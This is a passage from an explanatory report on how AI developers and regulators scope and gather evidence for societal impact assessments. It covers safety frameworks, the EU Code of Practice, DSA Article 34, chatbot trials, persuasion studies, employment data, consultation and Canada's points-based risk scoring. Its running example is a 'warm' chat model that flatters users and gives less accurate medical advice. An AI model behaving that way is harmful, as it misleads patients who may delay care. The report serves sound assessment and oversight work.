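| A false rumour about polling hours keeps 300,000 people from voting | Excluded, because nobody dies or loses money | Below the figures, but possibly in scope as manipulation |
| Doctors who rely on a model lose skill, and 3,000 patients die over ten years | Large enough, but slow and perhaps reversible | Excluded, because there is no single incident |
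| Hiring tools built on a model turn away older applicants | Excluded, unless the lost wages are enormous | Excluded, because there is no single incident |

The lower floor adds the poisoning to the scope, but little else. The words "single incident" exclude most of the harms that a widely used product causes gradually, however large the total. The voting rumour is in scope because OpenAI's 2026 definition covers risks of severe harm "including" those above the figures, which lets the company add a category by name. It has not added one for discrimination or lost skills.

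Other developers have shown that a safety framework can cover some of these cases. Meta's framework lists widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams among the catastrophic outcomes the company wants to prevent, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a minority of frameworks cover unlawful discrimination at scale and child sexual exploitation.

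Deaths and dollars are also poor units for some harms, such as losing the chance to vote. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked experts to estimate severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) across ten areas of harm, including civil rights, democratic norms and privacy as well as physical harm and financial loss. The experts still predicted that the most severe risks would be dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weaponization, so counting more kinds of harm need not lead a developer to neglect weapons.

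### Where other developers draw the line

Anthropic addresses catastrophic risk through its scaling policy and everything else through its usage policy and research. This split is clear, and it leaves researchers free to study effects that nobody could turn into a threshold. But Anthropic has made few commitments about how it will act on their findings. If its societal impacts team found that a warmer Claude gave worse medical advice, the scaling policy would not require Anthropic to delay the release. The usage policy does not fill this gap, because the model can flatter a user who has broken no rule.

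Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It applies to models that could be misused to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", where this would reasonably be expected to cause additional harm at a severe scale. Of the 12 company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, Google DeepMind's was the only one to cover all four areas they suggested: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and automated machine learning research.

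The wording still gives the company a lot of discretion, because it must decide which contexts are high-stakes and how large a change in belief is substantial. Stelling and colleagues complain that the framework refers to severe harm without defining it. A model that nudges millions of people towards useless remedies might not meet any of the conditions.

Most companies track two to four areas of risk and don't explain why they left out the others. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scored above 10% for documenting their reasons. Stelling and colleagues, who gave the scores, work for SaferAI, a non-profit that helped G42 write its framework. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk but don't show how the excluded risks fail to meet them. Cohere, which had the lowest overall score, was unusually direct about one exclusion. It left out radiological,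 nuclear and autonomy risks because it considered studies of their likelihood methodologically immature, which is a specific reason that others can dispute.

The review also found that no company had committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk. OpenAI had promised one in 2023, saying it would continually look for "unknown unknowns". A developer that assessed only a fixed list of risks from weapons and cyberattacks would have had no particular reason to notice that a friendly tone was making its model less accurate.

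### Longer lists to choose from

The EU's Code of Practice, finalised in July 2025, requires developers that sign it always to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also search for other systemic risks, considering public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include mental health, discrimination, privacy and the concentration of power. A risk found this way is in scope only if it meets the legal definition of systemic risk, and the developer makes the initial judgement.

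OpenAI's 2026 framework covers only the four specified risks. It is a public summary of a longer document, which may explain what else the company considered. The summary doesn't show whether OpenAI examined discrimination and ruled it out or never examined it. Some Members of the European Parliament had anticipated this kind of problem. In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn reported that these members were concerned that a draft of the code had made mandatory tests for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary.

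Article 34 of the DSA gives very large platforms and search engines four categories to assess:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and non-discrimination;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being.

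The article sets no minimum death toll or dollar loss. Platforms have to consider how severe and how probable each risk is, and whether their own design contributes to it. Bad medical advice from the warm chat model would fit the health category without proof that it killed 50 people in a single incident.

The platforms published their first assessments in late 2024. The reports covered the legal categories, but the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a network of digital rights organisations, found in an initial analysis in March 2025 that they concentrated on what users post and did not adequately address risks from the platforms' own design. A chat developer that copied this approach would miss most of the problem, because harmful text in a chat usually comes from the product itself, and whether it appears depends on design choices such as the model's tone, its memory and how readily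 it agrees.

ChatGPT may have to follow Article 34 itself. OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, far above the DSA's threshold. At the start of 2026, the European Commission was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT, and the duties begin only if it is designated. A designation limited to search could leave out conversations that don't use search. Developers can use the four categories without waiting for the Commission's decision.

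Assessors can use *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023), by Irene Solaiman and colleagues, to identify harms that come from building a model as well as using it. The paper sets out seven dimensions of a base model, which Reuel and colleagues later searched for in developers' reports. Some of these, such as the treatment of the workers who label data and moderate content, would never produce an incident report. The paper separately lists effects that appear once people use a system, including changes in trust, inequality and work.

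Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) begins with the people affected. For each intended use, staff list the stakeholders and how each could benefit or suffer. They then consider what would happen if the system failed or someone misused it, and whether it could affect a person's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. This helps staff identify people whom a list of risks omits, such as the husband of a woman whom the model has talked out of seeing a doctor. Like the older forms, though, the template starts from intended uses, so it is awkward to use for a general chat model.

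Academic reviews cover an even wider range of impacts. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) started with 1,781 documents, analysed 86 papers and identified 13 categories of risk, ranging from environmental harm and structural discrimination to loss of control. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, uses five broad areas in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). It lists information integrity among the three most pressing, alongside criminal misuse and threats to critical systems. OpenAI made a very different judgement about persuasion in April 2025.

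Even the longest lists of impacts leave things out. The World Internet Conference excludes military uses, citing its research focus. Even with a long list, someone has to know the product well enough to ask the right questions about it. None of the 13 categories, for example, would lead directly to the question of whether a warmer tone makes medical advice worse.

### Why the same harms keep dropping out

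In Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, Andrew Maynard, who studies risk and innovation, looks for a pattern in these choices. He compares safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026, and identifies four filters that determine which risks tend to survive when a company writes its own framework. The filters are measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. The warm chat model suggests how each of them could remove a harm:

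- **Measurability.** A tester can count wrong answers about chest pain, but can't easily find out how lonely a user would have been without the model.
- **Severity.** One person's growing dependence on a chatbot looks trivial beside a chemical attack.
- **Auditability.** An outsider can check whether a filter blocks questions about nerve agents. Checking a promise to "avoid unhealthy attachment" would be much harder.
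- **Competitive cost.** If people like the warm version, a developer that makes it colder may lose them to a rival.

Maynard calls the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those that regulators select for it the "safety differential". Risks that fall out of the company's selection can become "orphan risks". He argues that little evidence points to a sudden rise in the danger of manipulation before May 2026, and that the change came from regulators gaining influence over the list. The timing supports him. But published documents can't prove why a company made a choice, and a harm that is missing from a framework may still have a team working on it. (Maynard wrote an earlier version of the paper with Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, one of the companies he studies, before revising it on his own.)

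Assessors can also miss a harm they included in the scope if the way they measure it doesn't capture what people actually suffer. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues argue that an "impact" is a measure that people construct so that an institution can evaluate and manage what a system does.

Suppose the developer defines the impact of its warm model as the share of medical answers that are unsafe. It cuts the share from 10% to 8% and reports an improvement. But the friendlier tone has doubled medical conversations from one million to two million a month, so the number of unsafe answers has risen from 100,000 to 160,000. The reported share is correct but is the wrong measure of impact, and even the number of unsafe answers doesn't show who acted on them.

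In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) make a similar argument about the debate as a whole. They write that supposedly objective risks result from human choices about what to name, measure and address, and that a technical framing favours technical fixes over rights, accountability and remedy. In the medical example, a developer that tracks only the error rate may build a better filter without ever considering whether it owes a remedy to the patient whose cancer went unnoticed.

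Assessors still need measures to compare two versions of a model. They can reduce the danger by describing the harm in plain words next to the number used to measure it, and by asking some of the people affected whether the number reflects what happened to them.

### The case for a short list

Companies have good reasons to keep some lists short. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) discusses "tripwires", capabilities that should trigger strong and potentially costly protections, including a delay in development or release if the protections aren't ready. A company can plausibly promise to stop for a few tripwires. If it promised to stop for any sign of discrimination, dependence, job loss or environmental harm, it would have to halt nearly every release, and its staff would soon learn to explain the signs away.

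Tripwires also depend on tests that people trust. If a model can guide a novice through a task as difficult as making a chemical weapon, most people will agree on what should happen next. A high score for persuasion is harder to interpret, because the same skill could help a smoker quit or a fraudster empty someone's bank account. A threshold without a convincing test would postpone the argument until release day, when the company is under the most pressure to ship.

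Limited attention is another reason to keep the scope narrow. OpenAI says it set a high bar for inclusion so that the most severe risks would receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms. Results from Stelling and colleagues give this argument some support. The median framework they scored earned 18% of the available marks, even though most companies covered only a few kinds of risk, so adding categories might produce little more than vague text about each. But the scores also suggest that a narrow focus has not yet made these companies rigorous.

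These arguments support a short list of risks that can automatically stop a release, but they are much weaker support for a short list of effects to examine. A developer can study whether its warm model makes people dependent without promising to withdraw the model if dependence reaches a certain level. It may learn that the effect is negligible, or that a small change to the product removes it.

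The World Internet Conference offers a way to connect the two lists by matching the response to the kind of harm. It recommends quick containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast, sustained monitoring for those that accumulate slowly, and thresholds set before deployment for those that may be widespread and hard to reverse. Help with a biological weapon would then need a threshold, while a gradual loss of skill among doctors would need sustained monitoring. OpenAI's preference for monitoring manipulation after release could be reasonable on the same grounds, provided that someone reviews the results and has the authority to act on them.

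### A scoping procedure that keeps track of exclusions

A developer could set the scope of an assessment in six steps:

1. **Build a long list.** Combine at least two published lists, since each has gaps. The DSA's categories and those of Solaiman and colleagues complement each other well. Add complaints from users, and ask a few people who know the likely victims, such as nurses or teachers, what is missing.
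2. **Write one sentence for each effect.** It should explain how the product could cause the effect and who would bear it. If nobody can write a believable sentence, drop the effect.
3. **Add up small harms.** Estimate the total across all users before deciding that an effect is too small to matter.
4. **Choose a response.** Decide whether the effect needs a threshold that can stop the release, a study before release, or monitoring afterwards.
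5. **Record every exclusion.** Note the reason, who will handle the effect instead, and what evidence would bring it back.
6. **Let someone else check.** A person outside the product team should be able to return an effect to the scope. The company should publish the record with the assessment.

An impact should not be left out at this stage just because it is hard to measure. If nobody knows how to measure it, it should stay on the list as a gap in the evidence, where the people deciding on release can see it. Otherwise the harms that researchers understand least will be the easiest to ignore.

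For the warm chat model, medical advice and emotional dependence would clearly be in scope. The record of exclusions might look like this:

| Excluded effect | Reason | Who handles it instead | What would bring it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | A change of tone adds no scientific knowledge | The team that runs the safety framework | Tests in which the warm version refuses dangerous requests less often |
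| Electricity use | Each answer needs about as much computing as before | The yearly assessment of the whole company | Answers or conversations become much longer |
| Bias in hiring | The chat product does not screen applicants | Firms that build hiring tools on the model | Evidence that recruiters paste CVs into the chat product |
| Loss of skill among doctors | The developer does not sell this product to clinics | Hospitals that use the model in their own tools | A survey in which many doctors say they use it at work |

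Some of these reasons are open to challenge. A warmer model might be easier to talk into helping with a weapon, for example, and a reviewer who thought so could ask for the refusal tests before release. Reviewers can raise such challenges much more easily when the developer has written down its reasoning.

OpenAI's decision in April 2025 to take persuasion off its list of risks meets this standard fairly well. The company gave a brief reason and said that its usage rules and misuse investigations would cover persuasion instead. It did not say what evidence would put persuasion back on the list, so nobody could later cite a finding that met OpenAI's own criteria and ask it to reconsider. Most of the other companies that Stelling and colleagues reviewed gave no reason for the risks they left out.

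The record need not take long. At 20 minutes each, a list of 60 effects would take 20 hours to discuss, and later assessments can reuse most of the entries. The column naming who handles an effect instead will cause the most trouble, because someone can easily write down a team or a customer without asking them. The developer should get each team or customer to accept the job in writing. If the hospitals reply that they had assumed the developer was watching for lost skills, the effect goes back into scope.

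## Gathering evidence of effects on people and institutions

The developer of the warm chat model has put medical advice and emotional dependence in scope. It knows from earlier experiments that extra warmth can add 10 to 30 percentage points to a model's error rate. That justifies some worry, but it doesn't show how many patients will put off seeing a doctor. To find out, assessors can test the model further, run trials with people, analyse real conversations, consult outside statistics, collect incident reports and talk to those affected. Each method provides a different kind of evidence, and a lot of one kind can't make up for the lack of another.

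### From a test score to a harm

Tests on the model alone are inexpensive and repeatable, harm no one, and suit comparisons of two versions under identical conditions. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that such tests measure what a model can do, which is different from the risk it poses.

Bad medical advice can hurt someone only if a user asks the relevant question, believes the answer and acts on it, and nobody corrects the mistake in time. Suppose that 8% of the warm model's answers about symptoms are unsafe and that people ask a million such questions a month. If 10% of those who get an unsafe answer act on it, and 5% of them come to harm, the model harms 400 people a month. If 30% act on it and 10% of them come to harm, the figure is 2,400, even though the test result is still 8%.

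Even the 8% may be unreliable. Ziosi and colleagues note that small differences in prompting can change a result, and that testers may give a model fewer tools, fewer attempts or less computing power than later users will. Most tests examine one model in isolation, and few both go beyond basic attempts to provoke bad behaviour and involve a representative number of people. Real tasks also tend to have vague goals and outcomes that are hard to measure. More realistic tests exist, but they are slow and expensive. According to Ziosi and colleagues, researchers have no consensus on how to infer real-world effects from test results.

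A bad test result can therefore be reason enough to fix a model, but most of the steps to harm happen outside the model, so a good result can't show that it is harmless.

### Trials with people

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which version of a product, so researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the version. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI used this method to study the emotional effects of ChatGPT. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice and an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal and open-ended). They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional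 dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

For a given amount of daily use, people assigned to either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent than people assigned to text. This counts against the assumption that a more engaging chatbot must make people more dependent. But the comparison has a weakness, because the engaging voice led people to use the chatbot for longer, an average of 6.16 minutes a day compared with 4.35 for text. Comparing people who use it for six minutes a day therefore matches average users of the engaging voice with unusually heavy text users, and the two groups may differ in ways the trial did not measure.

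The finding that drew the most concern was that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people. But the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, and a person may talk to a chatbot more because they are having a bad month. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising fell slightly across all participants, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain this.

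Trials of this size will also miss rare harms. If one user in 10,000 comes to serious harm, there is about a 90% chance that a trial of 1,000 people will include no cases. If researchers see none, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three in 1,000, which would be 300,000 people for a product with 100 million users.

### How long an effect lasts

Persuasion is easier to study than loneliness because researchers can record people's opinions just before and after a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

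The human opponents included a group of 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and earned bonuses for success. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

A second experiment helped to explain the gap. The models normally wrote about 294 words per message and replied in under a second. When the researchers limited them to human speed and about 50 words per message, their advantage over specially coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and across the groups this number closely tracked how persuasive the conversations were. The claims did not have to be true, because participants largely could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. For an assessor, this means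 that the length of a product's replies can change its influence on people, even though it looks like a minor design choice.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversation, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations. An assessment that measured opinions only on the first day would have overstated the AI's lasting effect almost sevenfold.

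The participants were also volunteers in a paid survey who talked for a median of 14 minutes, and few voters would give a campaign that much time. If a campaign invited a million voters to chat and 2% accepted, average opinion among the million would have moved by about 0.04 points months later. The result could be very different for a general chatbot that people consult every day, because repeated conversations might renew the effect, but single-conversation trials cannot test this.

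One study is rarely enough to establish an effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments on personalisation, which had conflicting results. In one, messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while another found only a small effect.

### What conversation logs add

A company that runs a chatbot can study how people use it outside experiments. OpenAI and MIT did this alongside their trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports about 36 million automated classifications of more than 3 million conversations. A language model looked for signs such as loneliness, pet names or requests for support, and no human read the text. The team also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months and received 4,076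 replies to a survey.

The logs and the trial gave different results for voice. In a preliminary sample of almost 400,000 conversations, most of the emotional signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. Yet in the trial, people assigned to voice did slightly better. The most likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation choose to have it aloud. With only the logs, OpenAI might have blamed the voice feature for a difference that came from who chose to use it. But the logs also showed that emotional conversations were concentrated in a small group of users, which OpenAI could easily have overlooked in the trial alone because the average participant talked for about five minutes a day.

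The analysis covered only English, and Phang and colleagues treat the classifications as a rough description of usage, not a precise reading of any one conversation. People chose whether to answer the survey, which appeared on ChatGPT's website even though voice mode was at first available only on phones. A more basic limit is that a log ends when the conversation does, so it may show that someone asked about chest pain but not whether they then called an ambulance.

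Outsiders also can't repeat the work, because only OpenAI has the conversations. But the researchers published the instructions they gave the classifiers, so another developer could run the same analysis on its own logs.

Anthropic publishes usage data more regularly. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Economic Index matches requests to Claude with a standard American list of work tasks. The index separates requests in which Claude does the task from those in which it helps someone do it. The March 2025 release covered only the consumer app. Later releases, up to April 2026, also include businesses that connect to Claude through their own software. This makes the index more complete, but a change between releases may partly reflect the wider coverage. The index also can't show whether an employer that uses Claude has stopped hiring.

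### Payroll records and the problem of cause

Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for effects on hiring in the records of ADP, an American payroll company. Their sample covered between 3.5 and 5 million employees at firms that appeared in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could plausibly affect.

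Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. More experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the study found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

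Economists disagree about whether AI caused this. Google economists blamed interest rates when the first version of the study appeared in August 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms and computing jobs. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them, according to the Anthropic index. Interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain.

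There are also good reasons for doubt. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, which could mean either that something other than AI is affecting graduates or that AI affects young workers by doing what they learned at university. Some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and the sample overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed jobs. In a plain-language summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers add that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation. They call their results descriptive and say they can't yet definitively establish the cause.

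An assessor could reasonably treat the study as a serious warning about AI in general. The study is much less useful for deciding whether to release a particular model, because payroll records don't show which company's AI an employer used, or whether it used any. The developer of the warm model would have the same problem with national statistics on health or education.

### Incident reports

An incident report can prove that a harm is possible and show how it happened. If a hospital describes a patient who stayed at home with a heart attack because a chatbot had reassured him, the developer can test for the same failure.

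Incident reports are a poor guide to how common a harm is. The AI Index, a yearly review from Stanford, counted 362 AI incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 the year before, according to The Manila Times (2026). The rise could reflect more harm, more people using AI or more journalists looking for stories. Ziosi and colleagues note that the main public databases rely on voluntary reporting and are hard to combine, whereas aviation has long-established reporting systems. Incidents that happen in private, such as distress after a conversation with a companion app, are unlikely to appear in these databases.

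### Asking the people affected

Consultation can reveal harms researchers had not thought of and show whether a proposed measure matches what people experience. It can't establish how common an effect is, because the small group consulted is not a representative sample of the public.

One of the most detailed procedures comes from British healthcare. In 2022, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London, worked with the National Health Service (NHS) to design an impact assessment for teams that wanted medical scans from a proposed national imaging platform. The institute first reviewed the literature and interviewed twenty stakeholders, according to techUK's *Event round-up*. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) covers uses of the scans such as research and training a medical product.

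The accompanying *Algorithmic impact assessment user guide* (2022) sets out the stages. A team first works through the possible effects of its system in a "reflexive exercise", then takes part in a workshop with people from outside the team. The result informs the decision on whether to grant access to the data. The assessment is published, and the team revisits it as the project develops.

In its announcement, *UK to pilot world-leading approach to improve ethical adoption of AI*, the British government made the assessment a condition of access to NHS data. It hoped that developers would involve patients and health workers much earlier, and expected better AI systems as a result. The government made these predictions at the start of the pilot, so they are not evidence that a workshop changed any product. The pilot also covered an existing collection of chest scans from Covid-19 patients,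 according to Computer Weekly's *NHS England works with Ada Lovelace Institute to tackle AI bias*.

The NHS could insist on participation because developers needed its scans. Nobody has the same leverage over a frontier developer that already has its data, unless a regulator or a large customer requires consultation. The right people to consult are also easier to find for a tool that reads chest scans than for a chat model with hundreds of millions of users. The developer of the warm model could start with groups that are likely to see the damage first, such as patients with long-term illnesses, carers, and nurses who answer telephone helplines.

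The direct cost need not be large. Paying ten participants £25 an hour for a three-hour workshop would cost £750, or £1,500 for two workshops. Recruiting people, preparing material they can understand and writing up the results might take staff ten working days. The greater risk is delay if participants object to something the company has already built, which is a reason to hold the first workshop early.

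To find out whether participation achieves anything, the developer should record each substantial comment and what it changed. A nurse might point out that counting unsafe answers misses patients who cancel appointments because the tone of a correct answer reassured them. The workshop has improved the assessment if the developer then measures cancelled appointments, but participants could fairly question its purpose if 40 comments led to no changes.

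### Who produces the evidence now

Developers hold the logs and control the models before release, yet outsiders publish most of the detailed work on social effects. Reuel and colleagues scored each source from 0 to 3 on each of their seven topics. A source received 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.72 and outside evaluations 2.62.

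Part of this gap probably comes from the method. The researchers found outside papers by searching for evaluations on these topics, so nearly all of them had something to report, while a developer's release report scored 0 on every topic it left out. The scores also measure how fully a source reported its work, so a badly designed study can still score well. Even so, an average below 1 means a typical developer offered less than a vague mention.

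Meta and Google scored highest in a comparison of 16 developers, with 1.18 and 1.17, while OpenAI averaged 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Scores for reporting on environmental impact fell especially far, from an average of 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Meta was an exception, earning full marks on the environment for Llama 4 in 2025, but its bias score fell from full marks for its first two Llama models to 1 for Llama 4. Only about 12% of developers' reports mentioned the workers who label data and moderate content.

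Some of the developers interviewed were frank about the reasons. One said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and was "something we downplay". Another called the environment a "touchy subject" on which companies stay silent because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Others gave more practical reasons, such as too few research staff and a lack of good tests. The interviews were few and underrepresented smaller organisations, but the admissions are hard to dismiss because the speakers had little to gain from them.

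Outside researchers also leave gaps. They concentrate on well-known American and Chinese models, so a model built for a less widely used language may get no independent scrutiny. Reuel and colleagues left out effects on society at large, so their scores don't show who is studying trust or inequality.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) comes closer to addressing that question. The non-profit, whose partners include AI companies and civil society groups, reviewed more than 150 documents about 13 developers to see whether they shared usage information, research on societal impact, reports of incidents and policy violations, and user feedback. The leading developers had made significant progress on usage information and moderate progress on the other three. The rest of the field had made only limited progress on incidents.

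According to the review, the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Developers report child sexual abuse material, for instance, but the prevalence of other misuse is unknown. They also prioritize security feedback over feedback about broader safety concerns. A developer that followed the field's best current practice could therefore report a lot about what its users do but little about who was worse off.

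*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on what they disclose. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index found that companies disclose especially little about how people use their main models and what effects that use has.

### A minimum set for medical advice

For one impact, the effect of the warm model's medical advice, the developer would need at least the following:

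| Evidence | Minimum | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 500 questions about symptoms, put to the old and the warm version inside the finished product and marked by doctors who don't know which version answered | Are the answers worse? |
| Trial | Several hundred volunteers assigned to one version or the other, with ethics approval and a follow-up after three months | Do people act differently, for example by putting off an appointment? |
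| Logs | A monthly count of medical conversations by topic and language, with the classifier checked against conversations that users agreed to share | How many people are exposed? |
| Outside records | Figures from a clinic or telephone helpline, from before and after the release | Does anything change outside the product? |
| Incidents | A way for doctors and relatives to report a case, and a written inquiry into each serious one | Is there a route to harm that nobody predicted? |
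| Consultation | Two workshops with patients, carers and nurses, the first before the developer chooses its measures | Is the developer counting the right thing? |

The test, the trial and the first workshop should come before a full release. The developer can begin collecting the remaining evidence during a limited release. A set of 500 questions is enough to detect a ten-point rise in the error rate, the smallest rise in the earlier experiments, but would not reliably detect a rise of one or two points. Detecting a rise that small takes thousands of questions.

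Evidence is probably too thin to support a rating if any of these is true:

- all of it comes from tests on the model alone;
- nobody knows how many people are exposed;
- the version that the researchers studied differs from the one on sale in its instructions, memory or tools;
- the people most at risk, such as children or speakers of other languages, are missing from the data;
- the harm takes longer to develop than the longest study lasted.

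When evidence about an effect is missing, the assessors should write "not rated", name the study that would fill the gap and give a date for it. If they wrote "low" instead, the company would benefit from not having looked for evidence.

Wide uncertainty doesn't always prevent a decision. In the earlier example, the model might harm anywhere from 400 to 2,400 people a month. If the company had set a limit of 100, it could decide at once to hold the model back. If the limit were 1,000, it would first have to find out how many people act on what the model tells them.

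## How existing schemes compute a risk rating

Most schemes use a risk rating to determine how much scrutiny or protection a system gets, because a company can't tell from a test result or a payroll record alone how much care a release needs. The rating is a level, colour or tier. Some schemes calculate it by adding up points from a questionnaire. Others look up likelihood and severity in a grid, grade the damage to particular people's rights, or match a model against a written list of capabilities. All of these methods make systems easier to compare, but they also discard information that someone may later need.

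### Adding up points

Canada's questionnaire for government departments has the most explicit arithmetic. Answers to its 65 risk questions add up to a "raw impact score" with a maximum of 169. The Government of Canada spreads those points over six areas:

| Area | What the questions cover | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, the people served, legal authority | 22 |
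| System | What the system does and who built it | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs and whether it keeps learning | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of administrative decision | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, income and the environment, and how long they last | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security, accuracy and bias | 55 |

The 41 questions about mitigation produce a second score, out of 77. A department that earns at least 80% of those points, which means 62 or more, takes 15% off its raw score. With 61 points, it takes off nothing. The result, as a percentage of 169, gives the level: Level I up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV from 76%. (A score of 85 comes to 50.3%, which falls between two bands, so the online tool presumably rounds.)

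Suppose a department builds a tool that decides whether to stop someone's disability benefit, and the department's answers add up to 96 points. That score is 56.8%, which puts the tool at Level III. If the department has 62 mitigation points, the score drops to 81.6, or 48.3%, which puts the tool at Level II. With only 61, the tool would stay at Level III.

The level determines what the department has to do. In 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* included these duties:

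| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published details of the system | Notice and published details of the system |
| Final decision | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A human must decide | A human must decide |
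| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

Under these rules, a single mitigation point would determine whether a human had to make the final decision about each person's benefit and whether the deputy head, the department's most senior official, had to approve the system.

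The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that an assistant deputy minister should approve systems at Levels I and II, and that from Level II upwards, anyone refused a benefit should receive reasons specific to their case. But it kept the rule that only Levels III and IV require a human to make the final decision. The government amended the directive in June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger accountability for senior officials among the main improvements.

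The 15% deduction can lower a system's level only if its raw score is not far above a boundary, for example between 51% and about 59%. A system with the maximum raw score stays at Level IV. Departments also can't lower a system's level by carrying out the duties in the table, because only a new assessment can change it.

Within those limits, a department can use paperwork to offset harm in its score. It earns mitigation points for things such as audit trails, records of consultation and a completed privacy assessment. Many of these are useful, but the deduction doesn't depend on whether they address the harm in question. Suppose the benefit tool wrongly cuts off 1,000 people a year. A department could earn 62 points with measures that catch none of these mistakes, and the tool's rating would still drop to Level II. If another department had an appeals team that corrected 900 of the 1,000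 mistakes within a week but earned only 61 points, it would get no deduction.

Another problem with adding points across areas is that a grave effect on people can't produce a high rating by itself, because a system needs points in several areas to reach Level III. The questions about effects on people and the environment account for 52 of the 169 points, fewer than the questions about data. A system with the worst possible answers on impact would score only 31%, or Level II, if it had no points in the other five areas, although no real system would score zero in all of them.

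Under the form's instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on questions about risk, a team that never looked into how long a harm lasts can get a lower risk score than one that did.

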